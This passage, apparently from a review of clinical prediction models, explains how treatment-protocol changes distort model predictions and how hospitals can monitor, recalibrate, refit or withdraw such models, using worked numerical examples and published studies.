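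Randomised trials allow a stronger test. Because patients are assigned the drug at random, regardless of severity, the researcher can test the model on the untreated arm without weights. However, this excludes about half the sample, and trial patients may differ from those the hospital treats.

Developers can also take the treatment effect from trials and estimate the rest of the model from ordinary records. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, call this approach pragmatic and promising. If trials show that a drug halves the odds of the outcome, the developer fixes that effect in the model instead of estimating it from patients whom doctors selected for treatment. The trial effect must hold for the hospital's own patients, and among people with the same values of the model's other inputs.

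Using a model repeatedly can also count a treatment's benefit twice, a problem that Sperrin and colleagues address in a 2026 study of records from 4 million people in Britain. Suppose a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 starts a drug that brings it down to 130. At the next visit, the model lowers the predicted risk once for the drug and again for the lower blood pressure, even though lowering blood pressure is part of how the drug works. The researchers avoid this by continuing to use 140, the last value before treatment. Another version of the model, which allows for several drugs and lifestyle changes, combines an ordinary prediction at the first visit with causal estimates for later changes. Its average calibration error was 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a version that used causal effects throughout. Good calibration against recorded outcomes can't confirm the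 predicted effect of a treatment that a patient didn't take, so that prediction still depends on the trials and on assumptions about how the treatments work.

When no trial exists, a researcher can at least calculate how much unmeasured confounding would change the answer. *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) does this for treatment effects by varying the share of patients it affects. In a simplified version for the severity example, the researcher sees a 14% risk in the untreated half and assumes the same risk for most of the treated half. If 10% of the treated patients could have had any outcome without the drug, the overall untreated risk lies between 13.3% and 18.3%. If the share is 20%, the range is 12.6% to 22.6%, which includes the true 20%. The researcher can't tell from the data which share is right, but a model that fails across the whole plausible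 range probably has a real fault.

A protocol change with a known date can supply some of the missing evidence. If a hospital starts giving the drug to every severe patient in March, its severe patients from before March include some who went untreated. If nobody received the drug before March, treatment depended on the date rather than on a doctor's judgment, much as in the British Columbia study of rituximab. Researchers can then use the earlier patients' outcomes to test whether a model predicts untreated risk correctly, as long as the rest of those patients' care resembles what patients receive now.

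## Monitoring deployed models when care changes

Once a model is in use, evidence about its errors accumulates gradually. In the drug example, wider prescribing lowered the risk of the outcome from 18% to 12%. If the hospital sees 200 of these patients a month, the model predicts 36 events a month, but only about 24 occur. If the risk were still 18%, the monthly count would vary around 36 with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.18 × 0.82), or 5.4. A count of 24 is about 2.2 standard deviations below 36, which suggests that the risk has fallen but could still be due to chance.

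### Detection delay

Suppose the hospital investigates whenever a month's count is at least two standard deviations below the expected number, which here means 25 events or fewer. A model that is still accurate would set off this alarm about once every three and a half years, so a hospital with 20 such models would have a false alarm about every two months. After the protocol change, the alarm has a 64% chance of going off in any given month. A limit of three standard deviations (19 events or fewer) nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lowers the monthly chance of detecting the change to 16%, so detection takes about six months on average.

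Adding monthly counts together works better than judging each month separately. After two months, the model has predicted 72 events and about 48 have occurred, a gap of 3.1 standard deviations.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. In the weak-cough example, with 1,250 discharges a year and a rise in risk from 5% to 6.4%, the gap would take about 21 months to reach three standard deviations.

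The outcome window adds to the delay. If the drug protocol changed on 1 March and the outcome took 30 days to observe, the hospital would not have complete results for March and April patients until the end of May.

### Signals that arrive before outcomes

Prescriptions would reveal the drug protocol within days. They tell the hospital that treatment has changed, but not how far the predictions are off.

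The model's inputs, predictions and any novelty scores are also available immediately, but they can't reveal a change in treatment that starts after the prediction.

Changes in where a hospital uses a model can also show up quickly. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) followed two models in daily use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. One predicts suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. The paper tracked this model's number needed to screen, the number of flagged patients staff must assess to find one who has the outcome. The monthly median was 19 in the first year, then jumped to 136 in February 2021.

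The jump coincided with the medical center's decision to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original type of patient, the number was still only 22. The model's accuracy had barely changed for that group, but a monitor that reported only the overall figure would not have shown this. After a change in inclusion criteria, a hospital should therefore track the original and newly included groups separately.

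### The Michigan sepsis alert

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a model from the software company Epic Systems that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to spurious alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic, when fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before. One of them chaired the committee that made the decision.

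*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis model's alerts after nurses said there were too many. The pause came between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission. Wong and colleagues then counted the same model's alerts in 24 hospitals, including Michigan's.

| Week, relative to first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
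|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert began to rise a week before the number of alerts did, because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and many of the healthier patients were no longer there. Even if none of these missing patients would have had an alert, their absence could have raised the share only from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts.

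These figures don't show whether the additional alerts were wrong, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy and the patients who remained were sicker on average. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so some alerts probably identified people in danger, even if bacterial sepsis was not the cause. The model was also weak before the pandemic. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and frequently raised false alarms.

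The main cause was a new disease, not a new treatment protocol. But the decision to cancel planned operations was a rule change, and it altered the model's patient population within two weeks. Alert counts showed the combined effect as it happened, so there was no need to wait for confirmed sepsis diagnoses.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up a committee to oversee their models and give staff an easy way to report problems to it. When a new treatment is introduced, the committee should check the models' accuracy and calibration, and doctors and nurses should report predictions that have become consistently too high or too low. The committee should also ask clinical departments about major changes in practice, such as a new order set (a standard bundle of tests and treatments that a doctor can order together). The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial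 Intelligence* cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. A department that plans to make such tests routine can warn the committee before the change takes effect.

### When alerts prevent the predicted event

The second Vanderbilt model predicts readmission within 30 days. Its ratio of observed to expected readmissions showed no trend for two and a half years, and then may have begun to fall. Davis and colleagues point out that a falling ratio could mean the model's calibration has worsened or the hospital has become better at preventing readmissions.

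A model can look less accurate because it prompts better care. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, each with a 40% risk of sepsis without extra treatment. Doctors respond by giving antibiotics early, which halves the risk, so 20 patients develop sepsis instead of 40. The share of alerts followed by sepsis falls from 40% to 20%, and the model looks half as accurate even though it helped prevent 20 cases.

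*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) concludes that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. By then the model is part of the treatment protocol, because its output helps determine who gets treated.

Retraining on the new outcomes can undo the benefit. The updated sepsis model would predict a 20% risk for such patients. If the alert threshold is 30%, it would stop flagging them, doctors would stop treating them early, and their risk would return to 40%. Lenert and colleagues recommend including treatment in the model and closely monitoring its performance.

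How much a model's predictions change outcomes depends on how doctors respond to them. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that lowered hospital mortality by making doctors more likely to give high-risk patients antibiotics. This influence of predictions on outcomes is called performativity. Doctors' use of TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it, so its influence may grow or shrink over time even if the software stays the same. Doctors' trust in a model matters for patients as well as for monitoring, and *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) constructs a case in which a more accurate model leads to worse outcomes.

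A new protocol and a successful alert can both lower the outcome rate in the same month. One way to separate their effects is to compare patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, since their underlying risks are nearly the same. If only those above the threshold do better than predicted, the alert is the more likely cause, because a protocol that covers everyone should help both groups.

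### Self-fulfilling predictions

A model can also look accurate because decisions based on its predictions harm patients. Suppose a hospital gives an intensive treatment to 100 frail patients and 100 stronger ones. With the treatment, 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the stronger ones die, and a model predicts exactly those risks. The hospital then decides that the treatment is futile for anyone with a predicted risk above 50% and stops giving it to frail patients, 80% of whom die without it.

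| | Before the model | With the model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, frail and stronger patients | No predictions in use | 60% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Deaths among 200 patients | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 if tested | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.71 if tested | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, and the model's AUROC rises. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) formally describes a set of such models, whose use harms a group of patients while their predictions continue to rank patients well.

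The result in this example depends on the treatment helping the patients who lose it, and on those patients already having the highest predicted risk, so that losing it raises their risk further above everyone else's. If the hospital had instead withheld a helpful treatment from the low-risk patients, the two groups' risks would have moved closer together and AUROC would have fallen.

At first, miscalibration reveals the problem, because 100 patients die when the model predicted 80 deaths. If the hospital responds by retraining the model, this warning disappears. The updated model correctly predicts an 80% risk of death for frail patients who go untreated, so its calibration and ranking both look excellent while the hospital continues to withhold treatment from them under the same policy.

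Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions. Suppose that before doctors saw the predictions, 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% had the outcome. If the model is still well calibrated after deployment, 30% of such patients still have it. The same holds at every level of predicted risk, so decisions based on the model have not changed the outcome rate at any level.

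Applying this reasoning to a real hospital requires assuming that the rest of care stayed the same. A useful alert could lower the risk from 30% to 20% while a shortage of nurses raises it back to 30%, and the model would look well calibrated throughout. The argument also concerns only average outcomes, and decisions could help some patients with a 30% prediction and harm an equal number of others without changing the average. Even so, stable calibration is poor evidence that a model helps patients. A hospital that wants such evidence has to measure whether patients do better with the model than without it.

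### The cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small discrepancies until they are too large to be chance. After each patient, the program calculates the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted risk. It then adds these differences from every possible starting date up to today, and plots the largest total, ignoring whether it is positive or negative:

*C*(*t*) = max over *s* of |Σᵢ₌ₛᵗ (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)|.

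The program tries every starting date because nobody knows when the change began. In this invented example, 36 events are expected each month and care changes at the start of month 4.

| Month | Observed events | Difference from 36 | Chart value | Starting month that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | +4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 33 | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 41 | +5 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 24 | −12 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 27 | −9 | 21 | 4 |
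| 6 | 21 | −15 | 36 | 4 |

An alarm goes off when the chart value passes a control limit. With 200 patients a month, a fixed limit of about 42 would give a 10% chance of a false alarm over a year. A shortfall of 12 events a month takes about three and a half months to reach that limit. A hospital that knows the date of a protocol change can start the sum on that date. It then needs fewer patients to detect a shortfall, because it doesn't have to allow for large totals that might arise by chance from other starting dates.

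### Monitoring untreated patients

Feng and colleagues adapted the chart for models that predict a patient's risk under standard care, meaning without the extra treatment that an alert might prompt. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Keep only the patients who received standard care, because nobody knows what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment.
2. Use an initial group of patients, assumed to be free of any change, to estimate the outcome rate at each level of predicted risk.
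3. After each new patient, compare the outcome with the rate expected for that prediction. Use only earlier patients to calculate the expected rate.
4. Update the cumulative sum. The chart can look for one shift that affects everyone, or for a shift that varies with the predicted risk.
5. Simulate the outcomes many times as if nothing had changed, and set the control limit so that false alarms over the whole monitoring period stay below a chosen rate.

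The chart tracks outcome rates among patients with similar predictions because doctors tend to treat the patients with the highest predictions. If doctors come to rely more on the model, the untreated group will contain fewer high-risk patients and its overall outcome rate will fall, but the rate among untreated patients with a prediction of, say, 20% can stay the same.

This works under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction, treatment decisions are unrelated to what would happen without treatment. The second is that any difference between untreated patients and the rest stays constant over time at each level of prediction. The chart tracks only changes, so a constant difference doesn't affect it.

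A protocol change can violate both conditions. In the earlier severity example, 14% of untreated patients had the outcome under the old protocol, because most of them had mild disease. The new protocol treats severe and mild patients equally often, which raises the untreated outcome rate to 20%. With enough patients, the chart would trigger an alarm, although no patient's risk without the drug had changed.

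The hospital can solve this problem by tracking severity as well as the prediction. Within each severity group, the untreated risk is the same under both protocols, so charting the two groups separately would not trigger an alarm. To do this, the hospital has to know which traits the new protocol uses and record them. Wider treatment also leaves fewer untreated patients to monitor. In this example, the untreated share falls from 50% to 20%, so collecting the same number of untreated patients takes two and a half times as long.

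In simulations with a false alarm rate of 10%, Feng and colleagues compared their new chart with a Bayesian method and with a chart that tracked the Brier score using inverse probability weighting. The new chart generally detected a loss of calibration fastest. When the loss was greatest among patients with the highest predictions, detection slowed as doctors trusted the model more, because they then treated nearly all the patients who would have revealed the loss. At the highest level of trust, the new chart and the Bayesian method performed about equally well, but the weighted chart never detected the change, even though it used the true treatment probabilities.

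The chart was also tested on real records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. The model predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation and was trained on patients from January 2018 to May 2019. Monitoring started in mid-December 2019, with a 20% false alarm rate, and both the chart and the Bayesian method raised an alarm in late 2020. The anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, but the pandemic had also changed which patients had surgery and affected many patients' general health. The chart could not show which of these changes caused the alarm.

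The test provides limited evidence because the researchers assumed that the first condition held and saw only one alarm, using a method that allows false alarms 20% of the time. The model also ranked patients poorly. The researchers continually retrained another version and monitored it from October 2020. It set off no alarm, but its AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.59.

### Choosing what to monitor

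Hospitals also have to decide which kind of failure should set off an alarm. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) compared three options for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Doctors see the prediction and can schedule an early follow-up appointment, which may prevent the readmission.

| What the monitor checks | Advantage | Drawback |
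|---|---|---|
| How often high-risk and low-risk labels turn out to be right, on average | Easy to interpret | Can miss a failure in one group of patients |
| The same, within chosen groups | Can find a failure in one group | Needs more data at the start, and must allow for testing several groups |
| Whether predictions are more extreme than the true risk in any group | Needs no weights and detects changes fastest | An alarm may mean that the model was never well calibrated |

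The study simulated each of the three options twice, once with doctors choosing who got an appointment and once with partly random assignment. The resulting six procedures were meant to correct for the effect of appointments on readmission, while a seventh, naive procedure ignored it. In each simulation, readmission risk rose after the 500th of 4,000 patients, either for all patients or for only some.

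The naive procedure detected the change fastest when the risk rose for everyone, partly because appointments had already made the high-risk labels look wrong before anything else changed. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the procedures that corrected for appointments, the third option was consistently the best at detecting the change. Random assignment sped up detection when the risk rose among patients with an appointment, who would have been less common without it, but slowed detection when the risk rose among patients without one.

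The third option is well suited to rising risks but would miss the overprediction that often follows better treatment. It treats predictions as too extreme only when they are further from 50% than the true risk is. If better nursing lowers the true risk from 18% to 12%, a prediction of 18% is closer to 50% than the true risk, so the monitor accepts it. If the risk instead rises to 24%, the monitor counts the same prediction as an error. A hospital that expects a new protocol to improve outcomes needs a monitor that also checks for overprediction.

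### Tests with an agreed margin

Only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a monitoring plan, according to a review cited by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They propose replacing occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. The first tests check whether the data have changed. If so, another checks whether the model's performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin, and a further analysis looks for the patients most affected.

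The margin prevents alarms over differences too small to matter, but it also increases the delay. Suppose the hospital in the drug example accepts predictions that are up to 2 percentage points too high. It then has to show that the true risk is below 16% rather than 18%. If the observed rate is 12%, equally strong evidence requires about 410 patients, compared with 200 without the margin.

Repeating a test every month also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control errors across repeated tests. A hospital would need these methods if it monitored several models, groups of patients and measures at once.

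Late or missing outcomes are still the main obstacle. Dolin and colleagues suggest selecting the most informative patients for follow-up, or using an earlier outcome, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. A protocol change can make such a substitute misleading. If a new follow-up clinic prevents some early readmissions but only postpones others until days 31 to 90, the 30-day rate will fall more than the 90-day rate.

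Their tests also do not address what caused a drop in performance. The sepsis model whose alerts halved the number of cases would fail a test of its recorded accuracy, just as an outdated model would.

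## Restricting, updating or withdrawing a model after a protocol change

When a protocol change makes a model's predictions wrong, a hospital can limit who gets a prediction, suspend the model, correct it, rebuild it, or withdraw it and predict something else. The best choice depends on what the protocol changed.

| What changed | First response | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| New patients became eligible | Withhold predictions for them | Test the model on them, and refit it if necessary |
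| A stricter rule excluded some patients | Withhold predictions for them | Check calibration in the remaining patients |
| Risk fell by a similar proportion for everyone | Recalibrate | Keep checking calibration |
| A new treatment lowered one group's risk | Withhold predictions for that group | Add the treatment or the group to the model |
| An input changed its meaning | Suspend the model if that input matters | Translate the codes, or refit without the input |
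| The decision moved or disappeared | Withdraw the model | Choose a new index time or outcome and build a new model |

### Limiting or suspending use

In the midodrine example, a new rule let some patients leave the ICU 4 hours after a vasopressor infusion instead of 24. The hospital could keep using its discharge model but show no prediction until 24 hours after the infusion. Even this limited use needs checking, because the patients still in the ICU at that point would be a sicker group than before the rule changed.

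A hospital can restrict a model's use based only on information already known at the index time. If a new drug lowers the risk of patients who start it two days after the prediction, the hospital can't identify those patients in advance to exclude them.

A model may also need limits that the original criteria didn't include. In Leiden, de Hond and colleagues found that the retrained discharge model had an AUROC of 0.79 for surgical patients but 0.62 for internal medicine patients. The 95% interval for internal medicine was 0.44 to 0.79, so the evidence is too weak to justify excluding those patients. But 79% of the admissions were surgical, so a good overall AUROC is weak evidence of how well the model works in other specialties.

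Whether to suspend a model depends on how its errors affect decisions. In the earlier drug example, the model predicts an 18% risk when the true risk has fallen to 12%. If doctors act on any risk above 10%, they make the same decision at either risk, and the hospital can leave the model on while it prepares a correction. If they act only on risks above 15%, the error changes the decision for every patient, so the hospital should suspend the model or correct it at once.

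### Correcting the average risk

The simplest correction changes one number. A logistic regression model adds up a patient's characteristics on the log-odds scale:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = α + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the predicted risk, α is the intercept and each β is the weight of one characteristic. Vergouwe (2017) describes an update that changes only α, so that the average predicted risk equals the outcome rate in the new data. Lowering a risk from 18% to 12% changes the log-odds from −1.52 to −1.99, so the intercept must fall by 0.48, which multiplies every patient's odds by 0.62. The patients stay in the same order of risk, so AUROC does not change.

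That figure is exact only if every patient has the same prediction. Suppose half the patients have a predicted risk of 6% and half have 30%, which also averages 18%. Lowering the average to 12% then takes a change of −0.52, which gives new predictions of 3.7% and 20.3%. If the new protocol reduced everyone's risk by a third, the true risks are 4% and 20%, so the correction works well.

It fails when the new treatment reaches only some of the patients. Suppose every patient had an 18% risk, and a new treatment lowers it to 6% in the half who have a certain blood marker.

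| | Old prediction | True risk now | After the intercept change | After adding the marker to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the marker | 18% | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Patients without it | 18% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Average | 18% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

After the intercept change, the ratio of observed to expected outcomes is exactly 1.00, although every prediction is wrong. Patients without the marker had a correct prediction before the change and now have a wrong one. If doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, they will now stop treating these patients. The model needs a separate term for patients with the marker, which here would be −1.24 on the log-odds scale.

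*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that simple updates are difficult when the predictors' effects have changed and the calibration plot is uneven. In this example, a calibration plot would not reveal the problem because all the patients have the same prediction. The hospital would have to compare outcomes separately in patients the new protocol covers and those it doesn't.

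### Updating after a new treatment

In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated the arrival of a new treatment. They built a survival model on 10,000 simulated people and updated it every three months with data from new patients. After the first quarter, the treatment became available to the oldest people and then to younger ones, as COVID-19 vaccines did in Britain.

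They compared three ways of updating:

- Recalibration re-estimates the baseline risk and keeps the weight of every characteristic.
- Refitting discards the old model and estimates everything from the latest quarter's data.
- Bayesian updating starts from the old weights and adjusts them as far as the new data justify. A "forgetting factor" makes the old weights count for less, so that recent data have more influence.

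The table shows their calibration results as ratios of observed to expected events for the three quarters after the first update that included the treatment. In the second scenario, the 5% of the population with a particular illness could get the treatment at any age.

| Quarterly update | Treatment offered by age | Treatment offered by age or illness |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | 0.72–0.78 | 0.58–0.84 |
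| Refitting | 0.98–1.02 | 0.43–0.64 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.98–1.02 | 0.96–1.02 |

Without any update, the ratio in the first scenario was between 0.31 and 0.56. Recalibration removed much of the overprediction. Some remained, probably because more people got the treatment every quarter, so each correction was out of date by the time it was used.

Refitting did well in the first scenario and badly in the second, where too few people with the illness had been treated and then had the event. Refitting was possible in only 5% of the simulated datasets after one quarter of treatment, 25% after two and 32% after three. In the rest, Tanner and colleagues kept the previous model, as a hospital would have to. With larger datasets of about 11,000 people, refitting was possible between 65% and 99.5% of the time.

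Bayesian updating avoided this problem because it does not estimate everything from the new data. It also ranked patients best when the quarterly datasets were small. But when nothing in the simulation changed, all the updated models were slightly less well calibrated than the original, because every update adds some random error.

Tanner and colleagues then applied the methods to the records of a million people in Britain, to predict death from COVID-19 within 70 days. No method was consistently best. One model was recalibrated on data from August to October 2020, when deaths were rare. In the winter wave that followed, more than 20 times as many people died as it predicted, compared with about 1.8 times as many as the original model predicted. Models updated by refitting or Bayesian updating were almost perfectly calibrated for the same winter. Both methods could use local infection rates,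 which the original model lacked and recalibration could not add. A hospital that recalibrates after a protocol change runs a similar risk if the first few months are unusual, for example because staff are still learning the new rule.

### Choosing a method and a schedule

A statistical test can help researchers decide how large an update the data support. In a closed testing procedure, they first test whether a refitted model is significantly better than the old one. If it is, they test whether simpler corrections would do nearly as well, and use the simplest one that does.

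*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* compared closed testing with always recalibrating and always refitting. Every strategy was better than never updating. Closed testing and refitting never did better than recalibration, and often needed much more data to match it. When closed testing was given one quarter of data at a time, it selected no update 12 times out of 24 and refitting 5 times.

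This seems to conflict with the simulations, where recalibration performed worse than Bayesian updating. The new treatment probably explains the difference. If the characteristics already in the model still have the same effects, recalibration corrects what has changed without adding much random error. But a treatment given to only some patients is a new characteristic, which recalibration can't add to the model.

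*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used a different selection test, designed to improve future predictions with the smallest change to the model. The options were to keep the model as it was, correct its intercept, or apply a linear or more flexible recalibration. A monitor triggered the test whenever calibration deteriorated and selected which recent patients to use for the update.

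Researchers trained models on operations in American veterans' hospitals in 2013 and followed the models' performance from 2014 to 2023. The full dataset covered 1,739,666 operations. Over the decade, the system recalibrated the model for death within 30 days twice, the one for pneumonia four times, and the one for readmission six times. Calibration stayed stable for the death and pneumonia models, and improved for the readmission model to at least its original level.

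The updates had mixed effects on differences between groups:

- The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but more so for Black patients. Updating improved accuracy in both groups and left the gap between them.
- The readmission model's accuracy gap between women and men had widened. Updating brought it back to about its original size.
- The pneumonia model's calibration had worsened for men but not for women, which had narrowed the gap in calibration. Updating helped men more than women, so the gap returned to its earlier size.

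In the last result, the gap narrowed only because predictions for men became worse, so it is hardly a reason to leave the model uncorrected. The other two results show why a hospital should check each group after an update. All the available corrections calculated the new prediction from the old one alone, so two patients with the same old prediction still got the same new one. As in the blood-marker example, such a correction can't fix an error that affects only one group among patients with the same prediction.

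An update can also change how many patients a model flags. As the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, the original model overestimated risk and flagged more people, so it caught a growing share of the patients who were readmitted. Recalibration reduced that share to below its original level. If staff could still see as many patients as before, they could have lowered the alarm threshold at the same time.

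Hospitals can update a model on a fixed schedule or when a problem appears. The British cardiovascular score QRISK is updated every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process* (Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh, 2024) compared the two approaches for a model of five-year survival in cystic fibrosis, using British registry data on 9,933 people. New treatments have greatly improved survival in this disease.

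Under the "proactive" approach, a Bayesian update was considered every year and adopted in nine years out of ten. Under the "reactive" approach, the model was updated only if performance fell by a set amount or a new predictor became available, which happened in six of the ten years. Both approaches usually gave better calibration than the original model. In the four years without a reactive update, the reactive model was slightly better calibrated than the proactive one.

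In the tenth year, one model had an observed-to-expected ratio of about 0.71 when left unmodified and 0.81 with the proactive approach. The other had a ratio of about 0.77 when left unmodified and 0.91 with the reactive approach. Even the updated models predicted too many deaths, perhaps because the latest update still relied on five-year outcomes from people who had spent much of that time on older treatments.

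Waiting for a model's performance to fall can delay the response to a new treatment. At first, few patients have received the treatment and fewer have a known outcome, so the overall figures barely change. Tanner and colleagues suggest that news of the treatment could itself trigger an update. A hospital that is changing its own protocol knows about the change before it treats the first patient.

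### Too little data after the change

In the drug example, about 24 of the 200 patients in the first month of the new protocol have the outcome, so the 95% interval for the new average risk is 8% to 17%. After three months it narrows to 10% to 15%. These estimates are precise enough for a rough intercept correction. In the blood-marker example, only 100 patients a month have the marker and about 6 of them have the outcome, so the interval for their risk after one month is 3% to 13%.

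Refitting a whole model on a small sample usually makes it worse. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* reports that refitting a score on 250 people from a new survey lowered its AUROC by about 0.04 in each of four survey years. Typically, 19 to 27 of the 250 people had attempted suicide.

Evidence from clinical trials can help, because Bayesian updating can start from their results, as Tanner and colleagues point out. Suppose a trial found a treatment effect of −0.9 on the log-odds scale in patients with the marker, with a standard error of 0.3. The estimate from the hospital's first month is −1.24, with a standard error of 0.42. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives −1.01, or a risk of 7%, and narrows the interval to between 5% and 11%. If the trial's result doesn't apply to the hospital's own patients, the combined estimate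 will be wrong despite its narrower interval.

Records from before the change are also useful if the treatment is not new. In the drug example, the outcome occurred in 20% of patients without the drug and 10% with it, and the protocol raised the share treated from 20% to 80%. Suppose the hospital has 900 patients from before the change, 180 treated and 720 untreated. To match the new protocol, it can count each treated patient four times and each untreated patient as a quarter of a patient. The weighted group is 80% treated, and its outcome rate is 12%, the correct risk under the new protocol.

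This estimate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for an estimate from 100 patients treated after the change. The method assumes that doctors chose patients for the drug based only on recorded characteristics, and the researcher would have to adjust for those characteristics. It can't be used for a new drug, because no patients treated before the change received it.

In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) reweighted old patients in a more general way. They used American insurance records from before and after October 2015, when hospitals switched to new diagnosis codes. With three months of new records, they adjusted the weights of the older patients so that each code was about as common in the weighted old data as in the new. This improved every model they tried for predicting heart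 failure and stroke in 2016 and later. But the method only matches the inputs, so it can't account for a change in treatment that starts after the prediction and leaves those inputs unchanged.

Training only on the newest data can also make a model's performance decline faster. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared a model trained on a single year's data with a method that draws on several years to find relationships that persist. At a second hospital, the single-year model's performance was 11.5% lower after two years, compared with 2.6% lower for the other method. That comparison concerns gradual drift, and relationships that have persisted for years may no longer hold after an abrupt protocol change.

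### Retraining in Leiden

Retraining can improve a model when there is plenty of data, as it did for the Amsterdam discharge model. De Hond and colleagues tested the original model on Leiden patients from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.72. They then trained new versions on Leiden's own records. A version trained on data from 2011 to 2015 reached 0.79 on the same patients, and adding the next two years of data made no difference.

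Retraining may not account for the whole gain, because the Leiden version also had new inputs, including ICU specialty and more severity measures. Its raw predictions were too extreme, so it needed recalibration as well.

To judge whether the improvement mattered, de Hond and colleagues calculated net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. At a 10% risk threshold, net benefit was 0.015 for the new model and about 0.01 for the recalibrated original. The difference is equivalent to correctly flagging 5 more patients who would return or die per 1,000 discharges, with no extra false alarms.

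This study examined a move to a new hospital rather than a change of protocol. De Hond and colleagues took the steady AUROC across training periods as a sign that nothing in Leiden had shifted enough to affect performance. Differences in how often the two hospitals recorded some measurements may reflect different clinical protocols, but the study didn't test whether these differences caused the original model's weaker result. The study also had 10,052 admissions, and a hospital that has just changed its discharge rule would need years to collect that many under the new rule.

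### Foundation models for patient records

Developers can reduce the number of new patients they need by starting from a model already trained on a large body of records. A foundation model for patient records is trained without labels for any particular outcome, for example by predicting which diagnoses, tests and drugs will appear in a patient's record the next day. Developers can then use its summary of each patient's history as the input to a simple prediction model. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* notes that recent models of this kind need fewer patients with known outcomes to adapt to a new task.

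Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, tested whether foundation models also stay accurate for longer. They trained foundation models on Stanford patients' records and used them to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, admission to intensive care, and readmission within 30 days. For comparison, they trained ordinary logistic regressions on lists of the codes in each patient's record. They trained both kinds of model on patients admitted between 2009 and 2012.

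By 2017–2021, AUROC for predicting intensive care had fallen by 3.3% with the foundation model and 8.0% without it. For readmission, it fell more with the foundation model (7.3%) than without it (4.4%). Neither approach was consistently better calibrated. The foundation model slowed the decline in AUROC on some tasks, which is more than most training methods designed to resist shifts had achieved in the Boston ICU data. But Guo and colleagues studied general change over a decade. A foundation model trained before a new treatment existed was not trained on any data about how that treatment affects outcomes, so the hospital still has to wait for those outcomes or use evidence from trials.

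### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

More data won't help if the model has altered the outcomes it learns from. In the earlier sepsis example, early treatment after an alert cut patients' risk from 40% to 20%, and a model retrained on those outcomes stopped flagging similar patients.

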